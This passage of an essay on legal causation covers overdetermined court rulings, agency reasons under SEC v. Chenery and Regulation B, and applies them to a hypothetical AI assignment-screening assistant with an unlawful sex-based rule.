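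| Age discrimination (2009) | age was a but-for cause | no burden shifts | employee loses |
| Sex discrimination by the but-for route (2020) | sex was a but-for cause | no burden shifts | employee loses by this route |

### Two grounds for one ruling

Courts also make overdetermined decisions. A judge might dismiss a claim both because the plaintiff filed it too late and because the contract behind it was invalid, when either ground would have been enough. In later cases between other parties, American courts generally treat both grounds as binding precedent. The Supreme Court said in *Woods v. Interstate Realty* (1949) that when a decision rests on two grounds, neither is a side remark.

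It is less clear whether the same parties can argue about the contract again in another lawsuit. A court's finding usually prevents this only if the finding was essential to the judgment. Under the first Restatement of Judgments (1942), both alternative grounds had this effect. Under the second (1982), neither does unless an appeals court upheld both. American courts remain divided on the question.

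The later position uses something close to the but-for test, since the judgment would have survived without either one of the findings. It also has a practical justification, because a judge may examine a ground less carefully when another already settles the case, and the loser has less reason to appeal against a mistake in one ground if the other will stand. These are good reasons to allow a second hearing, but they don't show that the judge had no reason for the dismissal. A finding can guide future courts even if it is too weak a basis for preventing the parties from contesting it again.

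### The grounds an agency gave

Courts give more weight to the stated reason when they review decisions by government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from stock they bought during its reorganization, relying on what it took to be established court doctrine about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that the doctrine didn't support the order and refused to uphold it on other grounds the agency might have used. The Commission then reached the same result for reasons based on its own expertise, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

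The first ruling mattered even though the managers lost both times. Congress had given the decision to the Commission, and a court that supplied a better reason would have been making the decision itself. An appeals court reviewing a lower court, by contrast, can usually uphold a correct result that the lower court reached for a wrong reason.

If an agency gives two independent grounds for an order and one fails, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., will generally uphold the order on the other, unless it appears that the agency would not have acted on that ground alone. This is consistent with *Chenery*, which doesn't require every stated ground to be sound. But the court cannot uphold the order on a ground the agency never used, even if that ground would have been sufficient.

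US credit regulation applies a similar idea to decisions that combine a scoring system with individual judgment. The official commentary on Regulation B, the federal rule on credit applications, requires a lender that denies credit to take its stated reasons from the part of the process that the applicant failed, so the lender can't cite a ground merely because it would have been enough. If the score alone led to the denial, the reasons must come from the scoring system. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and a loan officer then denied the application, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment, even if the score had used the same facts. If the score was inconclusive and the officer then denied the application, the reasons must come from both.

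### When an assistant cites an unlawful rule

The workplace assistant's privacy rule is lawful, so applying it is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose instead that a company's assistant screens requests for overseas assignments, and its rule layer contains an unlawful rule against sending women. The rule rejects an employee's request, and the learned component also rejects it because she doesn't speak the required language. The arbiter uses both answers, and the log cites the rule.

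Under the 1991 law, the employee has a strong argument that sex was a motivating factor, because the rule's objection reached the arbiter and was enough for the refusal. If the company proves that the assistant would have rejected her anyway, she can't get damages or a court order sending her overseas. That proof concerns what she lost, so it doesn't contradict the log, which records what the assistant acted on.

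The assistant's design could change the case. If the rule was an idle guard, the company could argue that sex played no part in this refusal, although the employee could still cite the rule as evidence of discrimination in general. If the rule was a filter, the learned component never considered her request for an assignment. The company could rerun the component with her request restored, and a rejection would help show that the company "would have taken the same action", as the 1991 law requires. Under the stricter view of the four justices in *Price Waterhouse*, though, her language skills could not excuse the company, because they hadn't motivated the decision at the time.

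Rerunning a decision gives the company better evidence than most employers have. Justice White thought an employer's credible testimony about what it would have done could be enough, while the four justices wanted objective evidence in most cases. If the learned component rejects the request in 93 percent of reruns, the company has good evidence that the outcome would have been the same. The same figure would weaken the case of an older employee challenging an unlawful age rule, because it suggests only a 7 percent chance that age was a but-for cause. Such percentages may not settle a case by themselves, since Wright and Puppe argue that courts should and usually do require a belief about what happened, not just a statistical probability.

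If the company has deleted that version of the network, nobody can run the test. Under the 1991 law, the company would struggle to limit the remedy, because it has to prove that the decision would have been the same. In an age discrimination case, the missing evidence would hurt the employee instead.
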